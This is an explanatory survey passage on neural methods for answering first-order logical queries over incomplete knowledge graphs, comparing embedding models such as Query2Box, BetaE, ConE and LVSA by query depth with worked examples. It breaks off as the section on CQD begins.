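# Neural models answering first-order logical queries over knowledge graphs: how reasoning depth affects accuracy

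## Logical queries over incomplete graphs, and three measures of depth

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities. Each link has three parts, as in (Marie Curie, birthplace, Warsaw) or (Warsaw, country, Poland). Wikidata is a public example with more than 100 million items, and most large technology companies keep their own graphs. A program can answer questions by following links. To find the country where Curie was born, it looks up her birthplace, Warsaw, and then Warsaw's country, Poland.

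Since about 2018, researchers have trained neural networks to answer such questions even when some of the links are missing, a task called complex query answering. The network takes a logical formula rather than an English sentence as input and ranks every entity in the graph from most to least likely to be an answer. Accuracy is usually much lower on long chains of links than on single links. The cause may be the length itself, the number of links the network has to predict, or a failure to combine steps it has learned one at a time. These possible causes are easy to confuse because lengthening a chain tends to change all of them at once.

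### Why links are missing

*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons why knowledge graphs are incomplete. Their sources have gaps, and some sources are inaccessible, such as printed documents with no digital copy. Extraction programs miss statements even in text they can read. On TACRED, a popular benchmark, the best programs found only 75 per cent. Human editors also have limited time. The survey's sample entry for Marie Curie lists her Polish citizenship and Nobel Prize in Physics, but lacks her Russian and French citizenships and her Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

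The gaps can be very large. *Neural Graph Reasoning* (Ren, Galkin and colleagues, 2023) cites counts in which 93.8 per cent of the people in Freebase, a collaboratively built graph, had no recorded place of birth, and about half of the artists in Wikidata had no recorded date of birth. Longer chains are more likely to have a missing link. If each link had an independent 80 per cent chance of being in the graph, a chain of three would be complete only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

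Under the closed-world assumption, any link missing from the graph is false. Most web-scale graphs instead use the open-world assumption, under which a missing link may be true or false.

### The query language

Queries in this research are written in a fragment of first-order logic usually called EFO-1 (existential first-order, one free variable). In *Rethinking Complex Queries on Knowledge Graphs with Neural Link Predictors*, Yin, Wang and Song (2023) build these queries from atoms of the form r(h, t), which are true if relation r links h to t; h and t may be entities or variables. A query may negate atoms, join formulas with "and" (∧) or "or" (∨), and put "there exists" (∃) in front of variables. Exactly one variable, written here as T for target, has no quantifier. The answers are all the entities that make the formula true when substituted for T.

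An invented graph of ten links will serve as an example:

- **winner:** Orion Prize → Ada, Orion Prize → Ben, Orion Prize → Cara
- **expert:** Optics → Ada, Optics → Ben
- **employer:** Ada → Northgate, Cara → Northgate, Ben → Southgate
- **city:** Northgate → Leiden, Southgate → Turin

Here are four common query types over this graph. The letters in each name stand for the query's operations, p for projection and i for intersection.

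| Type | In words | Formula | As nested operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1p | Who won the Orion Prize? | winner(Orion, T) | winner[Orion] |
| 2p | Where do winners of the Orion Prize work? | ∃V. winner(Orion, V) ∧ employer(V, T) | employer[winner[Orion]] |
| 2i | Which optics experts won the Orion Prize? | winner(Orion, T) ∧ expert(Optics, T) | winner[Orion] ∩ expert[Optics] |
| 2i1p | Where do optics experts who won the Orion Prize work? | ∃V. winner(Orion, V) ∧ expert(Optics, V) ∧ employer(V, T) | employer[winner[Orion] ∩ expert[Optics]] |

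The last column is a flattened operator tree. The leaves of the tree are the anchors, the entities that the query names. Every other node is an operation on sets. A projection takes a set of entities to everything they reach through one relation, and an intersection keeps what two sets share. Drawn out, the tree for the 2i1p query is:

```
employer
└── intersection
    ├── winner ── Orion Prize
    └── expert ── Optics
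```

A program evaluates the query from the leaves up. The Orion Prize leads to {Ada, Ben, Cara} and Optics to {Ada, Ben}. The intersection is {Ada, Ben}, and their employers are {Northgate, Southgate}. We can then remove the link from the Orion Prize to Ada and run all four queries again.

| Type | Answers with all ten links | Answers without (Orion Prize, winner, Ada) |
|---|---|---|
| 1p | Ada, Ben, Cara | Ben, Cara |
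| 2p | Northgate, Southgate | Northgate, Southgate |
| 2i | Ada, Ben | Ben |
| 2i1p | Northgate, Southgate | Southgate |

Three of the queries lose an answer. The 2p query loses none, because Cara also won the prize and works at Northgate. The 2i1p query cannot reach Northgate through her, because she is not an expert in optics. The effect of a missing link therefore depends on both the shape of the query and whether other paths lead to the same answer.

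### What the language leaves out

In *Benchmarking the Combinatorial Generalizability of Complex Query Answering on Knowledge Graphs*, Wang, Yin and Song (2021) allow negation only as one side of an intersection, as in "winners of the Orion Prize who are not experts in optics". On its own, "not an expert in optics" would return nearly everything in the graph, including cities. Even the restricted form is a problem when links are missing. Razniewski and colleagues point out that, under a strict open-world reading, a query for Nobel Peace Prize winners who are not US citizens must return nothing, because any winner might have a US citizenship that the graph lacks. Benchmarks avoid this problem by treating any fact missing from their full graph as false.

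These queries officially omit "for all". *Beta Embeddings for Multi-Hop Logical Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs* (Ren and Leskovec, 2020), the source of a widely used set of test queries, excluded it on the ground that no entity in a real graph connects with all the others. That is a reason to exclude "T has a link to everything", but it hardly applies to the bounded form that people actually use, such as "prizes whose winners are all experts in optics". The graph's incompleteness would be a better reason, since a single unrecorded winner could make such a statement false.

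One of Ren and Leskovec's query types, "pni", nevertheless contains a universal quantifier ("for all"), because it negates a whole two-link path before intersecting it with another condition. For example, the negation of "some winner of the Orion Prize works at T" is "for every x, either x did not win the prize or x does not work at T". Yin and colleagues used this to prove that the queries expressible as operator trees are not a subset of EFO-1. The trees also do not cover all of EFO-1, because they cannot express cycles ("people who work in the city of their birth"), two relations between the same pair of variables ("an author, but not the first author, of the paper") or branches that end in an unnamed entity instead of an anchor.

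Queries with several free variables fall outside EFO-1, and their answers are tuples. *Neural Scalable Symbolic Search Framework for Complex Logical Queries* (2026) notes that a model must rank |E|ᵏ candidates for a query with k free variables, where |E| is the number of entities. A graph of 14,505 entities has about 210 million candidate pairs. Some useful queries, such as "everything reachable through any number of *part of* links", can't be expressed in first-order logic.

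Many papers with "first-order" in their titles therefore test only a narrow class of first-order queries. This helps a study of depth because tree-shaped queries are easy to compute. Answering arbitrary EFO-1 queries is NP-complete even on a complete graph, so no known method is fast in every case. For the tree-shaped queries in the standard data sets, Yin and colleagues showed that computation time grows only linearly with the number of terms in the query, whereas earlier papers, including Ren and Leskovec's, had described exponential growth. On a complete graph, a longer chain needs a few more look-ups but loses no accuracy. Long chains must therefore be hard for neural models because of the missing links or the approximations the models use instead of exact look-up.

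### Depth, conditions and missing links

"Complex" can mean at least three things in this literature.

Query depth is the number of projections on the longest chain from an anchor to the target. The number of conditions is the number of anchored branches that the query intersects. Both are properties of the query type, and Wang and colleagues sort their query types by essentially these two numbers. The number of missing links is a property of a particular answer and depends on which links are in the training graph.

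The following query types each have three atoms, so an answer can require at most three predicted links. The 1p2i type intersects a two-link path with a one-link condition.

| Type | Query depth | Conditions | Missing links behind an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3p | 3 | 1 | 0 to 3 |
| 2i1p | 2 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| 1p2i | 2 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| 3i | 1 | 3 | 0 to 3 |

The distinction matters in practice. On one standard graph, Ren and Leskovec's model scored 42.5 out of 100 on 3i queries and 10.0 on 3p queries (the scale is explained below). Both types have three atoms, so the size of the formula does not explain the difference.

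To see the third measure at work, suppose that only five of the ten example links are available for training: Cara's prize, the two optics links, Ada's job at Northgate, and Northgate's location in Leiden. The other five are missing. (In a real benchmark Southgate and Turin would have some further training links, or a model would have nothing to learn about them from.) Consider the 3p query "in which cities do winners of the Orion Prize work?":

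∃V₁, V₂. winner(Orion, V₁) ∧ employer(V₁, V₂) ∧ city(V₂, T)

The query has two answers, Leiden and Turin. Leiden can be reached through Ada or Cara, and either route needs only one predicted link, for Ada's prize or Cara's job, because the training graph contains the rest. Turin can be reached only through Ben, and all three links on that route are missing, so a model must predict all three correctly. The two answers therefore require different numbers of predictions, even though the query and its depth are the same.

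*Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?* (Gregucci, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) defines a reasoning tree as a pattern of links that connects the anchors to an answer in the shape of the query. An answer may have several reasoning trees, so the paper classifies it by the one with the fewest missing links, breaking ties by the fewest hops. The answer is trivial if no link in that tree is missing, partial-inference if the tree mixes training links and missing links, as for Leiden, and full-inference if every link is missing, as for Turin.

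Their example uses film data. The query, of type 2i1p, is for actors who performed in a film shot in New York and distributed on Blu-ray. Kirsten Dunst is an answer through *Spider-Man 2*, which requires predicting one missing link. Andy Serkis is an answer through *King Kong*, which requires predicting three. A table of results by query type groups both answers under 2i1p, although most benchmark answers require predicting only one link.

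### The standard test

Most experiments follow the protocol of *Query2box* (Ren, Hu and Leskovec, 2020), which divides a graph's links into training, validation and test sets and builds three nested graphs. The first contains the training links, the second adds the validation links, and the third adds the test links. The model learns only from the first graph. Each test query is evaluated on the answers found on the third graph but not on the second, so every answer depends on at least one link missing from the second graph. The model ranks each of these answers against all the entities that are not answers. Tuning uses validation queries, which are evaluated in the same way on answers found on the second graph but not on the first.

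The usual score is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). An answer ranked first scores 1, second 1/2, and tenth 1/10. The protocol averages these values over the answers to each query, and then over the queries of one type. The ranking is "filtered", which means that other correct answers are left out when computing an answer's rank, so placing one correct answer above another does not lower the score.

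Two 3p queries in the example graph can illustrate this, using the five training links above and no validation set. For "in which cities do winners of the Orion Prize work?", suppose a model's ranking begins Leiden, Northgate, Turin. Leiden has rank 1. Turin is third in the raw list, but its rank is 2 because Leiden is also correct and is excluded. The query scores (1 + 1/2) / 2 = 0.75.

The second query is "in which cities do experts in optics work?" Leiden is a trivial answer because the training graph contains the whole route to it through Ada, so the protocol discards Leiden. The remaining answer, Turin, depends on two missing links. Suppose the ranking begins Leiden, Northgate, Southgate, Ada, Turin. With Leiden removed, three wrong entities rank above Turin, so its rank is 4 and the query scores 0.25. The MRR for 3p is (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5, or 50 per cent. Averaging directly over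 the three answers would give 58 per cent. Ren, Hu and Leskovec rejected that method because queries with huge numbers of answers would dominate the result.

That choice matters for comparisons across depth because deeper queries have more answers. In the version of the test set that Ren and Leskovec released, which leaves out queries with more than 100 answers, the average on one graph is 1.7 answers for 1p, 17.3 for 2p and 24.3 for 3p, since each added projection tends to widen the answer set. The average for 3i is only 4.5 because each added condition narrows the set.

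The test has two weaknesses that affect all work that uses it. First, the full graph is itself incomplete, so the test penalizes a model for ranking a true but unrecorded answer first. Second, the test scores a ranking rather than a set of answers. Van Bakel, Aleksiev and colleagues (2021) argue in *Approximate Knowledge Graph Query Answering* that many applications need a definite list, and MRR does not reward a model for identifying where the list should end.

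Papers in this field repeatedly use two graphs, FB15k-237 and NELL995. FB15k-237 is a subset of Freebase with 14,505 entities, 237 relations and 310,079 links, of which 20,438 are test links. NELL995 is drawn from NELL, a system that gathers facts from the web. It is much sparser, with 63,361 entities, 200 relations and 142,804 links.

### Compositional generalisation

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of parts learned separately or in other combinations. For example, people who understand "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John", even if they have never encountered the second sentence. Researchers have long disputed whether neural networks have this ability. In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) attribute part of the dispute to disagreement about what compositionality means, and they break it into five separate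 tests. Two matter for logical queries. Systematicity is the ability to recombine known parts and rules, which is tested when a model that has learned projections and intersections is given its first 2i1p query. Productivity is the ability to handle lengths beyond those in the training data, such as a path of five links after training on paths of up to three.

Hupkes and colleagues also warn that the principle of compositionality is empty without a theory of syntax and a theory of meaning. Both are contested for natural language, but a logical query has an operator tree as its syntax and an answer set as its meaning. This makes query answering an unusually clean test of compositional generalisation. However, even a single step is unreliable because it involves predicting links that nobody has recorded, whereas in most tests of composition only the combining is hard. A model could therefore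 combine its steps perfectly and still become less accurate with each added step.

The standard test sets test systematicity on only a few query shapes. In both the Query2box data and Ren and Leskovec's, models train on 1p, 2p, 3p, 2i and 3i queries, while 2i1p, 1p2i and two types that use "or" appear only at test time. Neither set tests productivity for a model that trains on all the training types, because the longest path in the test is 3p, which is also in the training set. Of Ren and Leskovec's fourteen query types, five of which include negation, only 3p reaches depth three.

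## Embedding the whole query: GQE, Query2Box, BetaE and ConE

The first neural methods for these queries compute one object for the whole query and return the entities nearest to it. Each entity has an embedding, a list of learned numbers (usually a few hundred) that gives its position in a space. The model starts at the anchors' positions and applies one operation for each node of the operator tree, from the leaves up. No step looks up links in the graph, so missing links need no special treatment. The operation for "employer" leads from Ada to the region of her likely employers whether or not the graph contains the link. For the same reason, the model can't retrieve her exact employer when the graph does contain it.

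### Training on whole paths

Link predictors supplied the first projection operations. In the bilinear model, each entity s has a vector xₛ and each relation r has a square matrix Wᵣ, and the score of a link (s, r, t) is xₛᵀWᵣxₜ. In TransE, each relation is a vector wᵣ, and the score increases as xₛ + wᵣ gets closer to xₜ. Guu, Miller and Liang (2015), in *Traversing Knowledge Graphs in Vector Space*, pointed out that both models can follow a chain of relations, the bilinear model by multiplying by each relation's matrix in turn and TransE by adding each relation's vector.

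The bilinear version is exact when it has one dimension per entity. Let xₛ have a 1 in the position for s and 0 elsewhere, and let Wᵣ have a 1 in row i, column j if relation r links entity i to entity j, and 0 otherwise. Then xₛᵀW₁W₂xₜ is the number of two-link paths from s to t that follow relation 1 and then relation 2. Practical models have far fewer dimensions than entities, so their chains are approximate.

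Guu and colleagues trained each model in two ways, on single links only and on paths that they generated by random walks through the training graph. They then split the test paths of two or more links into those with a complete route in the training graph and those where every route lacked at least one link. Their measure was the mean quantile, the percentage of wrong candidates that rank below a correct answer, for which random guessing gives about 50. The results on a subset of Freebase were:

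| Model | Training | Complete route known | Every route lacks a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | Single links | 49.3 | 49.4 |
| Bilinear | Paths | 82.1 | 70.6 |
| TransE | Single links | 85.3 | 72.4 |
| TransE | Paths | 87.5 | 76.3 |

The bilinear model in the top row did no better than chance on the known routes, even though it had seen every link on them during training. It was failing to combine steps, and path training mostly fixed this. But TransE chained steps fairly well even without training on paths, and the single-link bilinear model scored 96.9 on known routes in WordNet, a graph of relations between words.

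Guu and colleagues attribute this to cascading error. Training on single links pushes the right entity's score above the wrong ones' only until it leads by a fixed margin, so the point the model reaches after one step may still lie some way from the right entity. This doesn't harm a single-link query, whose ranking is already correct, but the next step in a chain starts from the wrong place. They tried penalising the leftover distance directly, with weights from 0.001 to 100, but no setting helped. Training on paths did help, and it usually improved single-link prediction too. The bilinear model's single-link score on Freebase rose from 85.3 to 91.0.

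### GQE and the learned intersection

Hamilton, Bajaj and colleagues (2018), in *Embedding Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs*, added intersections. Their framework, GQE (graph query embeddings), represents a query as a single vector q. Its two operators and its score are:

- **Projection:** multiply q by a learned matrix for the relation.
- **Intersection:** pass each input vector through a small neural network, take the mean or minimum of the outputs in each dimension, and multiply the result by a learned matrix for the type of entity sought.
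- **Score of an entity with vector z:** the cosine of the angle between q and z, which is (q · z) / (‖q‖ ‖z‖).

For each training query, the program draws one answer and one wrong entity, and the loss is max(0, 1 − score(answer) + score(wrong entity)). For intersection queries, some of the wrong entities are "hard", meaning they meet one of the conditions but not all.

Hamilton and colleagues tested GQE on a biomedical graph with 97,000 entities and a graph of Reddit activity with more than 700,000. They removed a tenth of the links and asked queries of up to three links. They measured AUC, the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The best version reached 91.0 per cent on the biomedical graph and 76.4 per cent on Reddit. Long paths were the hardest query type.

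Training on complex queries instead of single links raised AUC by an average of 13.3% on the biomedical graph and 13.9% on Reddit across all model variants. The three variants in the main results table gained less, averaging 8.7 points on the biomedical graph and 6.9 on Reddit. The gains depended heavily on the projection operator. On Reddit, AUC rose from 59.8 to 76.4 with full matrices, but only from 72.2 to 73.3 with diagonal matrices.

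Testing against hard wrong entities exposed a weakness in GQE's learned "and". The model was good at finding entities of roughly the right kind but much worse at ruling out those that didn't meet every condition. On biomedical queries that only intersect one-link conditions, AUC fell from 98.9 against ordinary wrong entities to 74.3 against hard ones. On Reddit, it fell from 94.8 to 64.5.

### Query2Box, with a worked example

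A point has no size, so a GQE vector doesn't directly indicate how many answers a query has. Query2Box, by Ren and colleagues, replaces the point with a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. The box has a centre and an offset, which is half its width in each dimension. Each entity is a point, or equivalently a box with offset zero, and the entities inside the query's box are the predicted answers.

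- **Projection:** add the relation's centre to the box's centre, and the relation's offset to the box's offset.
- **Intersection:** take a weighted average of the input centres, with weights from a small neural network. In each dimension, take the smallest input offset and multiply it by a learned factor between 0 and 1.
- **Distance from an entity to the box:** d = d_outside + α · d_inside. The outside part is the distance from the entity to the nearest point of the box, and the inside part is the distance from that nearest point to the centre. If the entity is inside the box, the nearest point is the entity itself. Distances are sums over dimensions, and α was 0.2, so position within the box matters little.

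The training loss for a query is

−log σ(γ − d(answer)) − average of log σ(d(wrong) − γ),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and the average runs over 128 random wrong entities. The margin γ was 24. The loss is small when answers lie well within a distance of 24 from the box and wrong entities lie well beyond it.

The 2p query "where do winners of the Orion Prize work?" illustrates the arithmetic. Suppose training on the invented graph produced these two-dimensional positions: Orion Prize (1, 1), Ada (3.5, 2.5), Ben (4.5, 1.5), Cara (3.2, 1.6), Northgate (5.5, 6.2) and Southgate (6.8, 5). The relation "winner" has centre (3, 1) and offset (1, 1), and "employer" has centre (2, 4) and offset (0.5, 1).

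| Step | Centre | Offset | Area covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at Orion Prize | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | a single point |
| Add "winner" | (4, 2) | (1, 1) | 3 to 5 across, 1 to 3 up |
| Add "employer" | (6, 6) | (1.5, 2) | 4.5 to 7.5 across, 4 to 8 up |

The middle box contains all three winners, and the final box contains both their employers. Northgate is inside the final box, so its outside distance is 0. Its inside distance is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so d = 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. For Southgate, d = 0.36. The city of Leiden, at (9, 6.5), is 1.5 beyond the right-hand side of the box, so its outside distance is 1.5. Its inside distance is 2, measured from the centre to the point of the box nearest Leiden, so d = 1.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.9.

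If we add a third company, Eastgate, at (6.3, 6.8), that employs none of the winners, its distance is 0.22, so it ranks above Southgate, a correct answer. Yet every single-link query in the example gives the right result. The "winner" box puts the three winners first. The "employer" step, applied to one person at a time, puts the true employer first for Ada (0.06, against 0.46 for Eastgate), Ben (0.16 against 0.54) and Cara (0.18 against 1.10).

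The mistake occurs because the second step of the chain starts from a rectangle rather than three people. No winner is in the rectangle's top right corner, but the projection moves that corner along with the rest, and the corner lands on Eastgate. A chain can therefore fail even when each step works on its own and no link is missing.

Projection can also never narrow a box, because offsets are never negative. If a thousand people were all born in one country, the box for that country must still be at least as wide as the box for the people.

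### Query2Box's scores by type

Ren and colleagues trained on five query types and tested on nine, including two with "or": "2u" (entities that meet either of two one-link conditions) and "up" (the same followed by another link). The GQE in their comparison was a re-implementation that projects by adding a vector, as TransE does. The MRR scores were:

| Graph and model | 1p | 2p | 3p | 2i | 3i | 2i1p | 1p2i | 2u | up |
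|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, GQE | 34.6 | 19.3 | 14.5 | 25.0 | 35.5 | 8.6 | 15.6 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| FB15k-237, Query2Box | 40.0 | 22.5 | 17.3 | 27.5 | 37.8 | 10.5 | 18.0 | 19.8 | 17.8 |
| NELL995, GQE | 31.1 | 19.3 | 17.5 | 27.3 | 39.9 | 7.8 | 16.8 | 15.9 | 13.0 |
| NELL995, Query2Box | 41.3 | 22.7 | 20.8 | 28.8 | 41.4 | 12.5 | 19.3 | 26.6 | 15.5 |

Query2Box's boxes scored higher than GQE's points on every query type, but accuracy fell almost as much with depth. On FB15k-237, the 3p score was 42 per cent of the 1p score for GQE and 43 per cent for Query2Box. The lowest score was on 2i1p, which has a depth of only two but which the model had not been trained on. The model seems to have failed to recombine familiar operations, but Ren and colleagues trained no model on 2i1p for comparison, and the low score could also reflect the number of answers, since these queries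 had the most in the test set.

A simplified Query2Box, which averages the centres of intersecting boxes without learned weights, allows a cleaner comparison. Ren and colleagues trained it once on all five query types and once on single links only. On NELL995, single-link training raised the 1p score from 40.6 to 46.8 and lowered the 3p score from 20.0 to 16.0. On FB15k-237, 1p rose from 39.8 to 41.0 and 3p fell from 17.1 to 12.2. Because the model predicted single links better but answered three-link chains worse, the quality of single-link prediction cannot account for the whole drop with depth.

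How much path training helps seems to depend on the projection operator. In *Fuzzy Logic Based Logical Query Answering on Knowledge Graphs*, Chen, Hu and Sun (2021) trained three older models on single links only and tested them on Ren and Leskovec's newer queries. The 3p scores on FB15k-237 were 5.4 for GQE, 4.7 for Query2Box and 4.4 for BetaE, Ren and Leskovec's own model. With training on complex queries, the scores were 5.3, 6.8 and 10.0. The comparison is rough because Chen and colleagues copied the second set of scores from Ren and Leskovec instead of retraining the models. The pattern is still plausible, since GQE adds a vector at each step, and a sum of vectors needs little training to work as a chain. BetaE projects with a neural network, which behaves unpredictably on its own output unless it was trained on such inputs.

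Accuracy also falls much more with depth on the newer queries than on the original ones. Query2Box's 1p score on FB15k-237 was about 40 on both sets, but its 3p score was 17.3 on the original queries and 6.8 on the newer ones. According to Chen and colleagues, the newer set is harder because it limits the number of answers. A 3p score from the 2020 Query2Box paper is therefore not comparable with one from a later paper.

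### Negation and the laws of logic

Neither GQE nor Query2Box can express "not", since the region outside a box is not a box. BetaE can, because it represents each entity and each query by several hundred Beta distributions, which are curves over the interval from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive parameters. *Approximate Answering of Graph Queries* (2023) describes its operators. Projection is a neural network that turns one set of parameters into another. Intersection is a weighted product of the input distributions, which is again a Beta distribution. Negation replaces each parameter with its reciprocal, so negating twice restores the original. For example, negation turns (4, 4), which gives a hump in the middle of the interval, into (1/4, 1/4), which gives a valley there with peaks at both ends.

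*ConE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) represents each dimension of a query as a sector of a circle, with an axis (the direction it points) and an aperture (how wide it opens). An entity is a sector with aperture zero. Projection adds the relation's angles and passes the result through a neural network. Intersection averages the axes, with learned weights, and multiplies the smallest aperture by a learned factor between 0 and 1, much as Query2Box does with its boxes. Negation turns the axis through 180° and subtracts the aperture from 360°. For example, a sector with axis 30° and aperture 80° runs from −10° to 70°. Its negation has axis 210° and aperture 280°, and covers the rest of the circle, from 70° to 350°.

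Zhang and colleagues call ConE's negation an exact complement, which is true for a single sector but not for the 800 sectors ConE uses per query. An entity that falls inside the query's sector in some dimensions and outside it in others belongs neither to the query's region nor to the region for its negation. Most positions in ConE's space could therefore represent something that is neither an expert in optics nor a non-expert, which logic doesn't allow.

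Chen and colleagues drew up a list of logical laws that a query embedding ought to obey. Here is how the four models fare on some of them:

| Law | GQE | Query2Box | BetaE | ConE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B" equals "B and A" | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| "(A and B) and C" equals "A and (B and C)" | broken | broken | broken | broken |
| No entity fits "A and B" better than it fits A | broken | broken | broken | broken |
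| "Not not A" equals A | no negation | no negation | kept | kept |

Chen and colleagues did not examine ConE, so its entries are derived from its formulas. They credit Query2Box with the second and third laws. A true overlap of boxes obeys both, but Query2Box instead takes a weighted average of the boxes' centres, which Ren and colleagues found more expressive and robust. Two boxes A and B on a line, centred at 0 and 10 with offset 1 each, share no points. With equal weights, Query2Box's intersection is a box centred at 5, so an entity at 5 fits "A and B" perfectly even though it lies outside both boxes.

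BetaE also breaks the law of non-contradiction, under which an entity that fits A better should fit "not A" worse. For example, a query with parameters (1, 1), which describe a flat distribution, is identical to its own negation, because BetaE negates a query by taking the reciprocal of each parameter.

Chen and colleagues built a model, FuzzQE, that satisfies all of these laws. It represents each query as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and computes "and" by multiplying two lists element by element and "not" by subtracting each number from 1. On FB15k-237, its average score on queries with negation was 8.5, against 5.5 for BetaE. On 3p, FuzzQE scored 10.2 and BetaE 10.0. A small gap is expected there, because path queries such as 3p use only projections, and the laws govern "and", "or" and "not". FuzzQE's lead on 3p was larger on NELL995, at 15.7 against 11.4, but that gain has to come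 from its projection operator or its embeddings.

### Can one shape hold the intermediate answers?

The main objection to this family is that a single embedding may represent a query's intermediate answers poorly. After one projection there may be hundreds of these answers, with nothing in common except one link. The winners of a prize, for example, may work in any field and live in any country. A box or a cone has the same number of parameters whether it stands for one entity or a thousand, and it can represent a set accurately only if the members lie close together with no other entities among them. The Eastgate example shows this problem on a small scale.

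Ren and colleagues proved that, for common shapes, a model that represents each query as one shape needs a number of dimensions proportional to M to handle "or" over M queries whose answer sets do not overlap. This is because "or" can combine the queries in 2ᴹ ways, and each combination needs a separate shape. On FB15k, the graph from which FB15k-237 derives, they found 13,365 such queries for 14,951 entities, so the embedding would need about as many dimensions as the graph has entities. Hamilton and colleagues also assumed that the number of dimensions grows with the number of entities when they proved that GQE can answer every query exactly, but they used 128 dimensions in practice.

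Query2Box handles "or" by moving it to the last step. Any query can be rewritten as several queries without "or", joined at the end. Query2Box computes one box for each of these and measures an entity's distance to the nearest box. This handles the "or" that a user writes, but not the unions inside a projection. If Ada, Ben and Cara won the Orion Prize, "Where do winners of the Orion Prize work?" means "Where does Ada work, or Ben, or Cara?", and "there exists" is in effect an "or" over every entity in the graph. Moving that "or" to the last step would take up to 14,505 boxes for a 2p query on FB15k-237 and up to the square of that number for 3p, which is the enumeration that embedding methods are meant to avoid.

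Query2Particles, a 2022 model by Jiaxin Bai and colleagues, takes another approach. It represents each query by a small set of vectors, or particles, so that different particles can sit near different clusters of answers. This representation is richer, but its size is still fixed in advance.

ConE supports both "and" and "not", so it can compute "A or B" as "not (not A and not B)", which represents the union as a single cone. Zhang and colleagues measured how much this reduces accuracy by comparing it with keeping two separate cones. On 2u queries, the single cone lowered the score from 55.7 to 37.7 on FB15k, but only from 14.5 to 13.4 on FB15k-237.

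Two other findings suggest that the number of parameters is not the main limit at present. Doubling GQE's dimensions changed its 3p score on FB15k-237 from 14.5 to 14.4, and doubling BetaE's from 400 to 800 changed its score from 10.0 to 9.9. The width of ConE's cones indicates the number of answers about as well at depth three as at depth one, although the cones identify the answers themselves much less accurately. On FB15k-237, Zhang and colleagues computed a rank correlation between cone width and the true number of answers of 0.70 for 1p, 0.71 for 2p and 0.74 for 3p, while the MRR fell from 41.8 to 12.8 to 11.0.

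The projection operator itself is a more likely cause. If set A lies inside set B, everything reachable from A is also reachable from B. Zhang and colleagues drew 8,000 random pairs of nested cones and applied the same trained projection to both. On average, only 81 per cent of A's result lay inside B's. They consider this a good approximation, and it may be for one step, but a 3p query applies the operator three times, feeding each output into the next application. The learned intersection was less accurate, overlapping the true one by 61 per cent on average. Random cones may differ from those that real queries produce, so these figures are only a rough guide to the error in practice.

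### A vector symbolic successor

In *From Grounding to Skolemization*, Lu, Chen and Rao (2025) changed how the model handles intermediate entities. Their model, LVSA, borrows from vector symbolic architectures, which represent symbols as long vectors and combine them by simple arithmetic. LVSA's vectors are made of complex numbers. It performs projection by "binding", which multiplies an entity's vector by a relation's vector, element by element. It performs intersection by "bundling", which averages vectors and rescales the result.

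LVSA adds a neural network for the query's intermediate variables. Logicians can replace "there exists a V" with a Skolem function, which takes whatever V depends on and returns one suitable V. LVSA's network approximates such a function. For the 2p query about the Orion Prize, the network's inputs are the vector for "winner of the Orion Prize" and a vector for "has an employer". The intermediate vector therefore depends on both the preceding relation and the next one, whereas GQE, Query2Box, BetaE and ConE compute the intermediate set without using the next relation.

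This also partly avoids the problem of large sets, because a Skolem function only has to return one V that works. If it returns Ada, the query leads to Northgate and may miss Southgate. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how well the method recovers complete answer sets.

LVSA's training had three stages. The first learned entity and relation vectors from single links. With those vectors frozen, the second trained the network for intermediate variables on 2p and 3p queries, and the third trained a network for negation. The table compares LVSA's scores by depth with those of the older models on Ren and Leskovec's queries. The GQE and Query2Box figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who retrained both models with larger embeddings.

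| Model | FB15k-237: 1p | 2p | 3p | 3p as share of 1p | NELL995: 1p | 2p | 3p | 3p as share of 1p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQE | 35.2 | 7.4 | 5.5 | 16% | 33.1 | 12.1 | 9.9 | 30% |
| Query2Box | 41.3 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 17% | 42.7 | 14.5 | 11.7 | 27% |
| BetaE | 39.0 | 10.9 | 10.0 | 26% | 53.0 | 13.0 | 11.4 | 22% |
| ConE | 41.8 | 12.8 | 11.0 | 26% | 53.1 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 26% |
| LVSA | 49.2 | 15.8 | 12.1 | 25% | 61.0 | 22.2 | 18.9 | 31% |

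LVSA has the highest MRR in every column. On FB15k-237, though, most of the progress since ConE is on single-link queries, which gained 7.4 points, compared with 1.1 for three-link queries (3p). In every row, adding a second link lowers MRR the most, and adding a third lowers it much less. Lu and colleagues found that on the harder benchmarks that Gregucci and colleagues built, LVSA's average over fourteen query types on FB15k-237 dropped from 22.4 to 12.2, and ConE's from 17.1 to 8.5.

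For 3p chains, Lu and colleagues also compared the vector for each intermediate variable with the entities' vectors and scored how highly the valid intermediate entities ranked. The MRR was 52.4 for the first variable and 31.5 for the second on FB15k-237, and 61.7 and 47.1 on NELL995. They then filled every position in the chain, including the answer, with its top-ranked entity and checked whether all three links held. On FB15k-237, LVSA scored 34.4 on this test, far above its 12.1 for 3p answers. A likely reason is that a valid chain can end at an answer the training graph already supports, and the standard test discards such answers. The model can often find some correct route through the graph but has much more trouble with answers that depend on a missing link.

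## Chaining a link predictor: CQD, QTO and later search methods

GQE, Query2Box and their successors learn from many example queries how to combine steps, so a low score on long chains could mean that they learned this poorly. Another family of methods trains only a link predictor, a model that scores how plausible a single link is, and combines the scores with a fixed rule when a query arrives. This is the field's purest test of composition, because the combining step involves no learning. If accuracy still falls with depth, the cause must be the link scores, the rule or the search for good chains.

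### CQD's objective

Arakelyan, Daza and colleagues (2020), in *Complex Query Answering with Neural Link Predictors*, built the best-known method of this kind, CQD (continuous query decomposition). Their link predictor was ComplEx, a version of the bilinear model that uses complex numbers, and they converted its scores to numbers between 0 and 1. For the 3p query "in which cities do winners of the Orion Prize work?", CQD gives each candidate city T the score

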